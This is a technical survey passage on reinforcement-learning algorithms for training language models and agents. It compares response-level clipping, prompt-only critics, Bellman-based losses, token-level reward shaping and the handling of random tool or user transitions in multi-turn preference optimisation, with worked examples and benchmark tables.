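When the reward depends on the whole response, the exact weight for every token's term is 7.3, while PPO and GRPO use 1.01. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that a principled gradient from old samples also needs a correction for the preceding tokens. Leaving out this correction biases the gradient, but including it would make the weights vary enormously between responses. The first update on each batch is unaffected because every ratio is then 1.

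### Clipping whole responses

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, moved both the ratio and the clipping to the response level. Their method, GSPO, keeps GRPO's advantages but uses a length-normalised ratio:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it is 1.01 in the example. Without the exponent, a few tokens could change the ratio greatly, and responses of different lengths would need different limits. GSPO's limits are 0.9997 and 1.0004, much tighter than the GRPO baseline's 0.8 and 1.27. GSPO would therefore drop the example response if its advantage were positive, while GRPO would keep all 200 tokens.

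The limit on the average still lets long responses change more. A geometric mean of 1.0004 corresponds to a whole-response ratio of 1.08 for 200 tokens and about 55 for 10,000 tokens.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. The policy-gradient identity doesn't support this as a general rule, because the token-level gradient is correct for a whole-response reward as long as the samples come from the current policy. They also argue that GRPO samples only one token from each next-token distribution, which is too few for importance weights to work. But an importance weight has the right average even with one sample per prefix. GRPO's ratios are noisy, and they aren't exact weights because they leave out the rest of the response, but GSPO's geometric mean isn't exact either.

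The experiments comparing GSPO with GRPO are better evidence than this argument. They trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with each batch split into four parts, and tested it on competition mathematics and programming. With the same computation and number of prompts, GSPO had higher training reward and better benchmark results than GRPO, while clipping about a hundred times as many tokens.

The model is a mixture of experts, which activates only some blocks of its parameters for each token. After each update, about 10% of the blocks activated for the same response changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed a workaround that stored the old choice of blocks and reused it, while GSPO trained stably without one. Zheng and colleagues say they used GSPO for the latest Qwen3 models, and *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for every stage of training in a study of language-model agents.

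The clipping may matter more than the importance weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same kind of model with and without GSPO's importance weights, keeping the response-level clipping both times. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This is expected when the clipping limits are as tight as those of Zheng and colleagues, because the geometric mean stays close to 1 and multiplying by it changes little.

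Clipping whole responses also has drawbacks. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* points out that it discards tokens whose probabilities have barely moved, and that an acceptable average can hide large local changes. In a response of 10,000 tokens, one token could become 50 times as likely and the response would still stay within GSPO's limit. *HISPO* (2026) proposes clipping at a level between single tokens and whole responses, using segments chosen according to the model's entropy.

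*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a shared ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit. But GRPO already gives every token in a response the same advantage, and its ratios measure how far probabilities have moved, not how much credit each token deserves. Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant of GSPO that allows a different advantage for each token.

### A critic that reads only the prompt

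*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the advantage response-level instead. Its critic takes only the prompt as input and predicts the probability $V(x)$ that the model will answer correctly. Every token in the response then gets the same advantage, $R-V(x)$, where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The ratios and the clipping remain token-level, so SPPO would keep all 200 tokens in the example.

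They trained two models on mathematics problems without a KL penalty and report average accuracy on five benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO, one response per prompt | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | not applicable | 58.56 |

SPPO's lead over GRPO is about one point or less, which could be noise. The time savings are more substantial, because SPPO needs only one response per prompt while GRPO needs eight. Wang and colleagues report that SPPO reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. They left GSPO out of the comparison because they regard it as a remedy for problems with mixture-of-experts models.

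Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to a "tail effect", in which the critic's predictions separate correct solutions from incorrect ones only near the end. They call the resulting credit biased, but they ran PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no discounting, where the critic is only a baseline and can't bias the average gradient, however bad its predictions are. The advantage should also shrink near the end of a correct solution, because tokens written after the answer is settled should get little credit.

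A bad critic can still add variance, and clipping can turn that variance into a worse policy. A perfect critic that reads the whole prefix would give less variance than one that reads only the prompt, so SPPO's results suggest that a critic that reads the whole prefix is hard to train. This explanation fits an ablation in which Wang and colleagues gave PPO's token-level critic the same loss function as SPPO's critic, and training still collapsed.

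SPPO's critic is also far from perfect. On 200 prompts, its predictions correlated at 0.64 with the model's actual success rate. It predicted about 0.5 for prompts that the model almost never solved. A wrong answer to such a prompt gets an advantage of −0.5, which adds noise to the gradient but no information. GRPO avoids this noise because its advantage is zero when all eight responses fail, but it has to sample eight responses per prompt.

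### Learning from the Bellman equation

The algorithms described so far estimate a gradient from rewards. Another approach is to treat the policy itself as an estimate of soft Q-values and train it until the soft Bellman equation holds.

Brown and colleagues do this in KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ). They add a value output to the language model and define

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V_\theta(s)$$

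This relation holds for the optimal policy, and KLQ imposes it from the start. Training the Q-values therefore trains the policy as well, without a separate policy objective. The violation of the Bellman equation at token $t$ is

$$\delta_t=r(s_t,y_t)+V_\theta(s_{t+1})-Q_\theta(s_t,y_t)$$

where $r$ excludes the KL term. KLQ samples responses from the current policy and moves $Q_\theta(s_t,y_t)$ towards its current value plus $\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$, using a squared-error loss. At $\lambda=1$, the values of later prefixes cancel, and the target is the reward that followed minus the KL terms of the later tokens.

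Brown and colleagues prove that this method's idealised updates are the same as those of a modified PPO, which replaces clipping with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. So a method derived from the Bellman equation and one derived from the policy gradient can produce the same updates.

In Brown and colleagues' experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards on summarisation and dialogue, with the same amount of computation per update. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. However, each comparison used only 32 prompts, and they call the experiments preliminary.

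KLQ needs fresh responses, and ShiQ doesn't. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, start from the soft Bellman equation and rework it in several steps, the last of which extends it from one token to the rest of the response. For a whole response with its reward at the end, the result is the equation behind DPO, $r(x,y)=V(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. DPO compares two responses to get rid of $V(x)$. ShiQ estimates it and can therefore learn from single responses with a numerical reward. It applies the equation from every prefix to the end of the response:

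$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\geq t}\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\geq t}\mid s_t)}-V_\theta(s_t)\right)^2$$

Here $y_{\geq t}$ are the tokens from position $t$ onwards, and the whole reward comes at the end token. There is no separate network for $V_\theta$. Adding a constant to every logit at a prefix changes no probability, so that constant can store the value. If $v_\theta(s)$ is the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits, then $V_\theta(s)=\beta\,[v_\theta(s)-v_{\text{ref}}(s)]$.

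Subtracting $v_{\text{ref}}$ is a form of reward shaping that matters at the start of training. When every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal, but its raw logits generally violate the Bellman equation, so training would change it. With the subtraction, the loss in this case starts at zero. Clavier and colleagues sum to the end of the response because a loss computed only one token ahead would pass the reward back by about one token per update, so the first token of a 300-token response would receive no signal for hundreds of updates.

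The loss has the optimal policy as its only minimum if the data cover every response that the reference model can produce. Real datasets cover far fewer. With a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data, ShiQ reached a higher reward than DPO and about the same reward as a method that compares pairs of responses. In a 5 × 5 grid world with a reward of 4 along the way and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ found both rewards. The competing methods didn't use the position of the first reward, so this test shows the benefit of using that information more than the benefit of the loss.

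### Spreading the reward over the tokens

*DPO Meets PPO* takes that information from DPO. Its method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ with DPO and then runs PPO with a reward at every token:

$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

RTO also adds an ordinary reward model's score at the end token, partly to prevent extremely long or short responses. The DPO term changes each response's total reward, so RTO's optimum differs from that of PPO with the reward model alone. At the published settings of $\beta_1=0.05$ and $\beta_2=0.01$, the optimal policy contains the fifth power of DPO's probability ratio.

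The experiments used Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction and on Arena-Hard with a similar correction for style.

| Method | Where the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with an 8B reward model | End token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO with a 1B reward model | Every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Same total as RTO | End of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
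| Same total as RTO | End token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Total from the 1B reward model only | Every token, using DPO | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The second, third and fourth rows have the same total reward and therefore the same optimum, but the results get worse as the rewards arrive later. In the last row, the reward at the end token subtracts everything that DPO added earlier, which restores the reward model's total. The results are still close to RTO's, so *DPO Meets PPO* concludes that DPO helps mainly by shaping the reward. The main comparison with PPO is less controlled because the two methods used different reward models.

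It isn't obvious why shaping should help. If we shape the reward with a potential $\Phi$ that is zero after the response ends, the reward-to-go from prefix $s_t$ changes from $G_t$ to $G_t-\Phi(s_t)$. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, which a good critic could supply without DPO.

But this is only true at $\lambda=1$, and *DPO Meets PPO* used $\lambda=0.95$ for both PPO and RTO. Before the critic has learned anything, a reward 200 tokens later enters the advantage with a weight of $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, while a reward on the token itself has full weight. Dense rewards may therefore have helped because early tokens otherwise received almost no signal. A comparison at $\lambda=1$ would test this.

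*DPO Meets PPO* also reports that RTO matched PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data, and links this to a theorem on sample complexity. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens, responses have $H$ tokens, and each token's reward is its log-probability under some strong policy that gives at least one response a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more. To find the best response, a learner may have to try all $A^H$ responses if it receives only total rewards, but at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$ if it receives every token's reward. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, responses of 20 tokens and $\xi=3$, that is $10^{20}$ responses against $10^4$.

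The saving comes from the form of the rewards. Log-probabilities are never positive, so their running total can never rise. Once it drops below $-\xi\log A$, no continuation can be the best response, and the learner can discard all of them. A token reward that stayed at zero until the end would save nothing. The theorem also assumes that the learner observes the token rewards, while RTO has to infer them from comparisons of whole responses. Processing these comparisons with DPO adds no information to them.

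A second theorem does start from comparisons of whole responses. It assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, that the learner can compute the exact optimal policy for an estimated reward, and that the data cover the responses of the true optimal policy. The loss in the objective then typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. But a sum of linear token rewards is also a linear reward for the whole response, so a bandit learner could fit the same function to the same data, and the theorem doesn't show an advantage for the token-level description. The constant in its bound also grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward, which may grow with response length.

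### Is it harder to learn from outcomes?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare process supervision, which labels every step, with outcome supervision, which labels only the final result. They prove that if the data meet standard coverage conditions, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

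This is consistent with the gap between $10^{20}$ and $10^4$, which applies to a learner that must find the best response by trial and error, whereas coverage means that the data already contain enough of the relevant behaviour. Step labels can still be useful in practice, because a polynomial factor can be large. If the factor were equal to the length, a 500-step solution would need 500 times as much data.

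Finding out whether a single step is right can also be much harder than finding a good policy. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that outcome labels reveal a step's correctness only through differences in how often solutions succeed. If a step raises the success rate from 50% to 51%, it takes about 20,000 solutions with the step and 20,000 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. One reliable label on the step would be enough to show whether it is right. But a policy that gets the step wrong loses only one percentage point, so training can find a good policy without determining whether the step is right.

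Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward when the learner has a verifier or can sample continuations. One reason is that a policy's advantages along a complete response add up to the total reward minus a constant for the prompt, as they did for TDPO. In the tree, the reference model's advantages are 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B, and 3 or −3 for the endings after B. B followed by the good ending totals 2.5, which beats A, even though B has a negative reward. An algorithm that maximized only the next reward would still choose A.

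Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap in practice comes from the algorithms. RTO's ablations fit this view, since spreading the same total reward over every token, instead of giving it all at the end token, made a large difference to PPO.

### Exploration with deterministic transitions

Better credit assignment doesn't help with responses that the model never samples. Suppose the reference model produces one response once in $10^{15}$ attempts, its reward is 2 higher than that of every other response, and $\beta=0.05$. The optimal policy multiplies its odds by $e^{40}$ and produces it more than 99% of the time. An algorithm that samples from the reference model, or from a policy close to it, will practically never generate this response.

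Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), by Xie, Foster and colleagues, changes the DPO loss only by adding a term that encourages exploration. In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, obtains a preference between them, and refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. The added term is a small multiple of the log-probability that the policy gives to the reference model's responses, so minimising it moves probability away from those responses and towards others.

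The term amounts to more than a push away from familiar text. With deterministic transitions, the log-ratio of each response under the optimal policy equals its reward minus $V(x)$. Averaging over the reference model's responses and changing the sign gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=V(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]$$

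In the tree, this is 1.855 minus 0.5. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the bonus therefore favours one that implies a large possible improvement over the reference model. The learner samples from that policy in the next round, and the new comparisons show whether the improvement is real. More data can correct this optimism because it is about rewards the learner hasn't yet measured, but more data wouldn't remove the optimism bias in a random environment, which is about luck.

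Xie and colleagues prove that XPO gets close to the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with a limited number of comparisons, even if the reference model rarely produces good responses. The guarantee assumes that the optimal policy is among the candidate policies and that the learner can minimise the loss over all of them. The number of comparisons needed depends on how widely the candidate policies' responses can differ.

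Because transitions are deterministic, XPO can use the policy in place of separate reward and value models. With random transitions, neither the DPO loss nor the bonus would have this simple form. In a preliminary experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO needed fewer comparisons than versions of DPO without the bonus.

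## What changes when tools or users add randomness?

When a language model works as an agent, part of its context comes from tools or users. For example, the model writes a search query and a search engine adds the results, or it asks a question and a user replies. The model reads these added tokens, called observation tokens, but doesn't choose them. If the same query can return different results, the transition is random, and the values along a response no longer cancel as they did in the derivation of DPO.

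### The luck term

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what remains when the values don't cancel. Let $a_h$ be everything the model writes in turn $h$, $o_h$ the observation that follows, and $s_h$ the history before $a_h$. A trajectory $\tau$ has $H$ turns and earns its whole reward $R(\tau)$ at the end. Let $\ell_h$ be the log-ratio reward of $a_h$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference model. Then

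$$\ell_h=Q(s_h,a_h)-V(s_h),\qquad Q(s_h,a_h)=\mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V(s_{h+1})\big]$$

except that in the last turn $Q$ is simply $R(\tau)$. Eliminating $Q$ and adding up the turns gives

$$R(\tau)=V(x)+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ell_h+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big[V(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V(s_{h+1})\big]\Big]}_{\text{luck term}}$$

Each bracket compares the value of the state that followed with the average value of the states that could have followed. The brackets average to zero whatever the model does, but in a single trajectory their sum can be large. In the A/B tree where the environment supplies the second step, the parts are:

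| Trajectory | $V(x)$ | Log-ratio reward of the action | Luck term | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.620 | 0.380 | 0 | 1 |
| B, then the good ending | 0.620 | −0.620 | 3 | 3 |
| B, then the bad ending | 0.620 | −0.620 | −3 | −3 |

When someone compares two trajectories from the same prompt, $V(x)$ cancels but the luck terms don't.

The luck term vanishes if the history and the action determine the observation. A code interpreter usually meets this condition because the same code gives the same output, but not if the code reads the clock, downloads a web page or draws random numbers without a fixed seed. Live search engines, users and other agents generally don't meet it.

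### Three ways to treat the second step

Training code represents a trajectory as one long text in which the model's tokens alternate with observation tokens. Masking keeps the observation tokens in the context but removes their log-ratios from the loss. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under the two models, as they did in the KL penalty, which is an argument for masking. However, Xiong and colleagues point out that using this ratio in the DPO loss doesn't always lead to the optimal policy, because the luck term is still part of the reward that people compare.

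The tree shows the size of the problem. Suppose we have unlimited comparisons between trajectories from the reference model, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on total reward, and the reference model correctly gives each result after B a probability of 1/2.

| | Reference model | Correct causal policy | DPO with observations masked | DPO with observations scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
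| Probability of B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Expected reward | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.551 | 0.213 |
| KL-regularised objective | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.545 | 0.037 |

With masking, B has the same score after a good result as after a bad one, so training can at best match B's average win rate against A. This is 45%, the same as when we cut the responses to one token. The loss therefore attributes the effects of luck to the action. The correct policy instead depends on the average reward, which is 1 lower for B, so it chooses B 27% of the time.

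This error can also be pessimistic. If A had a reward of −1, the correct policy would choose B 73% of the time and masked DPO only 55%. The logistic function flattens at both ends, so symmetric randomness in the reward pulls the win rate towards 50%. Skewed randomness can cause larger errors. Suppose B's reward is 2 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, while A's is always 1. B is worse on average by 1.2, and the correct policy chooses it 23% of the time. But a bad outcome loses B only one comparison, however low the reward, so B still wins 66% of comparisons. Masked DPO therefore chooses B 66% of the time, and more than 99% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

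If the loss scores the observation tokens as though the model had written them, the optimism bias returns in full, and B gets its trajectory-level probability of 0.79. This probability also depends on how well the reference model predicts the tool's results. If the reference model gave the good result a probability of only 0.1, B's probability under the same loss would be 0.43, even though the tool itself had not changed.

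Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network, estimating the luck terms by sampling, and adding these estimates to the loss as a margin. In the tree, exact luck terms of +3 and −3 would restore the 27%. They leave this method for future work and note that it makes direct preference learning harder to distinguish from classical reinforcement learning.

### M-DPO and the code interpreter

Xiong and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a tool with almost no randomness. Their models solved mathematics problems in up to six rounds, writing Python code and reading its output. Their loss, multi-turn DPO (M-DPO), is the DPO loss with observation tokens masked. They state that it is valid only for deterministic transitions.

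They trained in three iterations on 60,000 prompts. In each iteration they sampled 30 solutions per prompt, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous one, and paired a solution whose final answer was correct with one whose answer was wrong. The main baseline was iterative DPO without masking. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO without masking | M-DPO |
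| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

These are small models from 2024, and their scores now matter mainly as evidence about masking. Masking raised scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points in every comparison.

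The optimism bias about random results can't explain this gain, because the interpreter is deterministic. Xiong and colleagues attribute it to the harm of learning to predict the interpreter's messages, which can be long and strange when the code is bad. The tree illustrates another possible reason. Suppose the tool always returns the bad result after B, but the reference model gives that result a probability of only 1/2. People then prefer A 98% of the time. Masked DPO can fit this only by lowering the probability of B to 2%. DPO without masking can also fit it perfectly by leaving B at 50% and lowering the predicted probability of the bad result to 0.9%. In that case, the model learns to predict that the bad result is unlikely instead of learning to avoid B.

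Updating the reference model mattered more than masking. Xiong and colleagues replaced it with the latest trained model after each iteration, which removes the long-run penalty for moving away from the starting point. With a fixed reference model, M-DPO brought Gemma-1.1 to only 79.9% and 48.0%, below DPO without masking.

The data also depart from the assumed Bradley-Terry preference model. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, it predicts that the wrong solution is preferred 27% of the time, but in these pairs it never is. Fitting these pairs perfectly would require infinite log-ratios, so the result depends on when training stops. The best checkpoints typically came after 150 to 600 steps.

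### Users who don't repeat themselves

In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) study conversations, where the luck term can't be ignored. They stress that the user's replies make transitions random, unlike in the single-turn problem. DPO therefore can't be read as learning a Q-function in conversations. In the tree where the environment supplies the second step, the Q-values of B and A differ by −1, but masked DPO learns log-ratio rewards that differ by only −0.20.

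They also object to the usual shortcut for multi-turn data, which treats everything before the last response as a fixed prompt. The earlier turns then come from another model, so the model being trained learns to continue conversations it would not have produced, which differ from the ones it will have in use.

Their method, REFUEL, starts from a history $s$ that the current policy $\pi_t$ produced. It samples two responses, $y$ and $y'$, continues both conversations to the end with the same policy, and has a reward model score them as $R$ and $R'$. It then minimises

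$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]-\big[R-R'\big]\right)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Each reward includes luck. But the best fit under a squared error is the average of the target, and the average of $R-R'$ is the difference between the two responses' Q-values under the current policy. For B and A in the tree, the target is 2 or −4 with equal probability. The average is −1, and with $\eta=1$ the new policy chooses B 27% of the time.

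REFUEL can average rewards because they are numerical, whereas DPO uses only which conversation was preferred. Classical RLHF can also average rewards. Its reward model may give a high score to a conversation that went well by luck, which is accurate for that conversation, and the reinforcement learning step then averages over the luck. DPO merges reward modeling and reinforcement learning into one step, which is harmless only when tools and users add no randomness.

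Repeating the update doesn't lead to the KL-regularised optimum, because each round measures the penalty from the previous policy. In the tree, B falls to 27%, then 12%, then 5%, and eventually to zero. Gao and colleagues prove that, if the regression succeeds on average, REFUEL does about as well as any policy whose conversations and responses the training distribution covers.

In the REFUEL experiments, Llama-3.1-70B-it played the user. With GPT-4 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL outperformed Llama-3.1-70B-it in long conversations, and REFUEL also beat DPO and a related regression method. The lead was largest in later turns, as we would expect if training on the model's own histories helps. It's less clear how much of the lead came from averaging out the user's randomness, and a simulated user may be more predictable than real people. REFUEL needs a simulated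 user because it must return to the same point in a conversation and continue from there twice.

### Constraining where the agent goes

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, changed the penalty instead. They note that the normalising term of the policy depends on the state, so it doesn't simply drop out when an agent passes through several states. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in the state-action occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$, which is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The objective is

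$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big)$$

The idea comes from imitation learning. A learner that copies an expert's actions has no guidance once a mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went. A constraint on occupancy gives it a reason to return to states the expert visited. A language agent can benefit only partly, because its history still contains the mistake, so it can't return to exactly the same state.

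If we could choose $d$ freely, the best choice would be $d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}/Z$, with a single $Z$ for all states. This $Z$ still fails to cancel between trajectories of different lengths, so Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's reward by its discounted length inside the Bradley-Terry model. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two occupancies. The resulting loss is a DPO loss that multiplies the log-ratio of step $t$, counting from 0, by

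$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

For a trajectory of four steps and $\gamma$ close to 1, the weights are about 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

However, an agent can't choose its occupancy freely. In the tree with a model-chosen second token, the formula implies that the agent acts at prefix B about ten times as often as it chooses B. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's optimum may be unreachable because each state contains the previous one, and describe DMPO as a good approximation. They add that no loss function can rigorously optimise the objective in general multi-turn environments.

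DMPO doesn't remove luck either. When the environment supplies the second step, each trajectory in the tree has only one action, with a weight of 1, so the loss is the same as in masked DPO and again gives B 45%. Shi and colleagues report that DMPO outperformed other methods on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks. Its extra weight on early steps may help for reasons unrelated to the occupancy constraint.

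### Training agents one turn at a time

By 2026, much of the work on agents used reinforcement learning on fresh trajectories. Luck doesn't bias these methods as it biases DPO, because they average rewards, but it does make their updates noisy. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the signal that a trajectory gives to turn $k$ into three parts:

$$R-\mathbb{E}[R]=\underbrace{R-Q(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{later randomness}}+\underbrace{Q(s_k,a_k)-V(s_k)}_{\text{this turn's advantage}}+\underbrace{V(s_k)-\mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{earlier events}}$$

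Here $Q$ and $V$ are average rewards under the current policy, with no KL penalty. In the tree, at the start of training, a trajectory with B and a good result gives B a signal of 2.5, which is B's advantage of −0.5 plus 3 from luck. The luck averages out over many trajectories, but it takes about 36 trajectories with B before the difference of 1 between A and B is twice its standard error.

The later randomness comes from the model's own later choices as well as from the environment. *SeeUPO* (February 2026) handles the model's choices by treating each turn as a separate agent and updating the last turn first. Before updating an earlier turn, it reweights the trajectories by how much more or less likely the later turns have become, so the update reflects the improved continuations. In the tree with a model-chosen second token, updating the second token first avoids the early drop in the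 probability of B that ordinary gradient training causes. If the environment supplies the second step, the order makes no difference, because no update can improve that step's result.

The experiments used AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated apps, and the multi-turn part of a function-calling benchmark. These are the average success rates for Qwen3-14B:

| Training | Average success rate |
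| --- | --- |
| None | 30.2% |
| PPO | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 42.4% |
| GSPO | 39.3% |
| SeeUPO | 60.8% |
| SeeUPO, first turn updated first | 55.2% |
| SeeUPO, random order | 42.3% |
| SeeUPO, rewards normalised within each group | 60.3% |
| SeeUPO, no normalisation | 47.1% |

The reverse order helps, as the theory predicts. But the paper's proof that the method reaches the best policy explains less of its performance than it seems to. According to *SeeUPO*, the guarantee holds without normalisation and breaks with normalisation within each group, yet the version that normalises within each group scored 13 points higher. SeeUPO also took about one and a half times as long per training step as the other methods.

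The formal model fits deterministic tools better than random ones. It defines each turn's policy as a function of the initial task and the language model's earlier responses, but not the observations. With a deterministic tool, the responses determine the observations, so leaving them out loses no information. With live search, a policy defined this way couldn't depend on what the search returned.

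RTPO (August 2026) keeps the reverse order but runs new trajectories for every turn. It first runs one complete trajectory and saves the state of the environment at each turn. Then, working backward from the last turn, it returns to each saved state, samples several alternative responses, continues each to the end with the current policy, and compares their rewards. The alternatives share the same past, so the effect of earlier events cancels out. Later randomness still affects the comparison, but its effect averages to zero. REFUEL uses a shared history in a similar way.

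RTPO's extra trajectories require much more computation. With ten turns and seven alternatives at each, it generates 395 turns for one prompt, compared with 80 for eight ordinary trajectories. It also needs an environment that can return to a saved state, so it can't be used with real users.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use a calculator and web search. They report that their method averaged 61.7% accuracy on eight benchmarks, about 4 percentage points above SeeUPO (57.7%) and 8 above GRPO (53.7%). The improvements of 10.76% and 21.50% that they highlight are differences between relative gains over the untrained model.

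*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes how much each of the model's own tokens counts in training. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 96% of the tokens written by the 3-billion-parameter model were reasoning, and the environment received only the short action at the end of each turn. The paper's method, ActFocus, gives less weight to reasoning tokens in the update and more to actions about which a reference model is uncertain. It raised the final success rate with PPO from 26.2% to 37.5%. Across all the paper's environments, the average gain was 17.0 points over PPO and 34.6 over GRPO, the latter partly because GRPO's performance declined less late in training with ActFocus.

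The reweighted update is no longer the gradient of the expected reward. He et al. support the reweighting with a correlation of 0.54 between uncertainty about actions and the variation in reward for the same prompt. The correlation was close to zero for reasoning tokens, but an action can still be bad because of the reasoning before it.

### When earlier reasoning leaves the context

Two responses with different reasoning but the same action have the same effect on the environment. Agent software often removes earlier turns' reasoning from the context to save space. When it does, the two histories lead to the same state, and the tree of prefixes becomes a network in which paths can meet.

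If the tool removes text by a fixed rule, the transitions are still deterministic, so the trajectory-level and causal backups still agree. But the argument about token rewards changes, because it relied on each prefix having only one path leading to it.

Suppose the model writes plan 1 or plan 2, the software removes the plan, and the model then writes step U or step W. With the full history, there are three unfinished prefixes (the prompt, plan 1 and plan 2), and comparisons of complete trajectories leave a free number, the potential, at each. Removing the plan merges the last two prefixes into one state, which leaves two free numbers. The shaping argument still works because both plans lead to the same possible steps, but the potential must now be the same after either plan. Comparisons therefore determine how much more reward plan 1 earns than plan 2, which they can't do with the full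 history.

This gain depends on the reward being a sum of terms, each determined only by a merged state and the action taken there. In a tree, any reward for the whole response can go on the end token, because the prefix before it contains the whole response and the plan. Merging removes the plan from that prefix, so some rewards cannot be placed there. For example, suppose U earns 2 after plan 1, W earns 2 after plan 2, and the other combinations earn nothing. No assignment of rewards to merged states and actions gives these totals.

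Hiding the plan from the model also lowers the best objective it can reach. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that chooses at random, the best policy with the full history picks the matching step 88% of the time and reaches an objective of 1.43. If the model can't see its plan, no policy does better than the reference model's 1.00. With a smaller $\beta$, the model can do better than the reference model by nearly always making the same plan, which it can then follow without seeing it.

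Li and colleagues give evidence that the missing text matters in practice. In a separate comparison, they let every method see the full history and attribute the much higher scores to this change. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, SeeUPO's accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 20.0% in the main experiment, and RTPO's was 66.7%, compared with 33.3%. On four mathematics benchmarks, RTPO led SeeUPO by an average of 2.8 points and ARPO, a method that branches trajectories after tool calls, by 1 point. Seeing the full history therefore made more difference on these problems than the algorithm's method of assigning credit.

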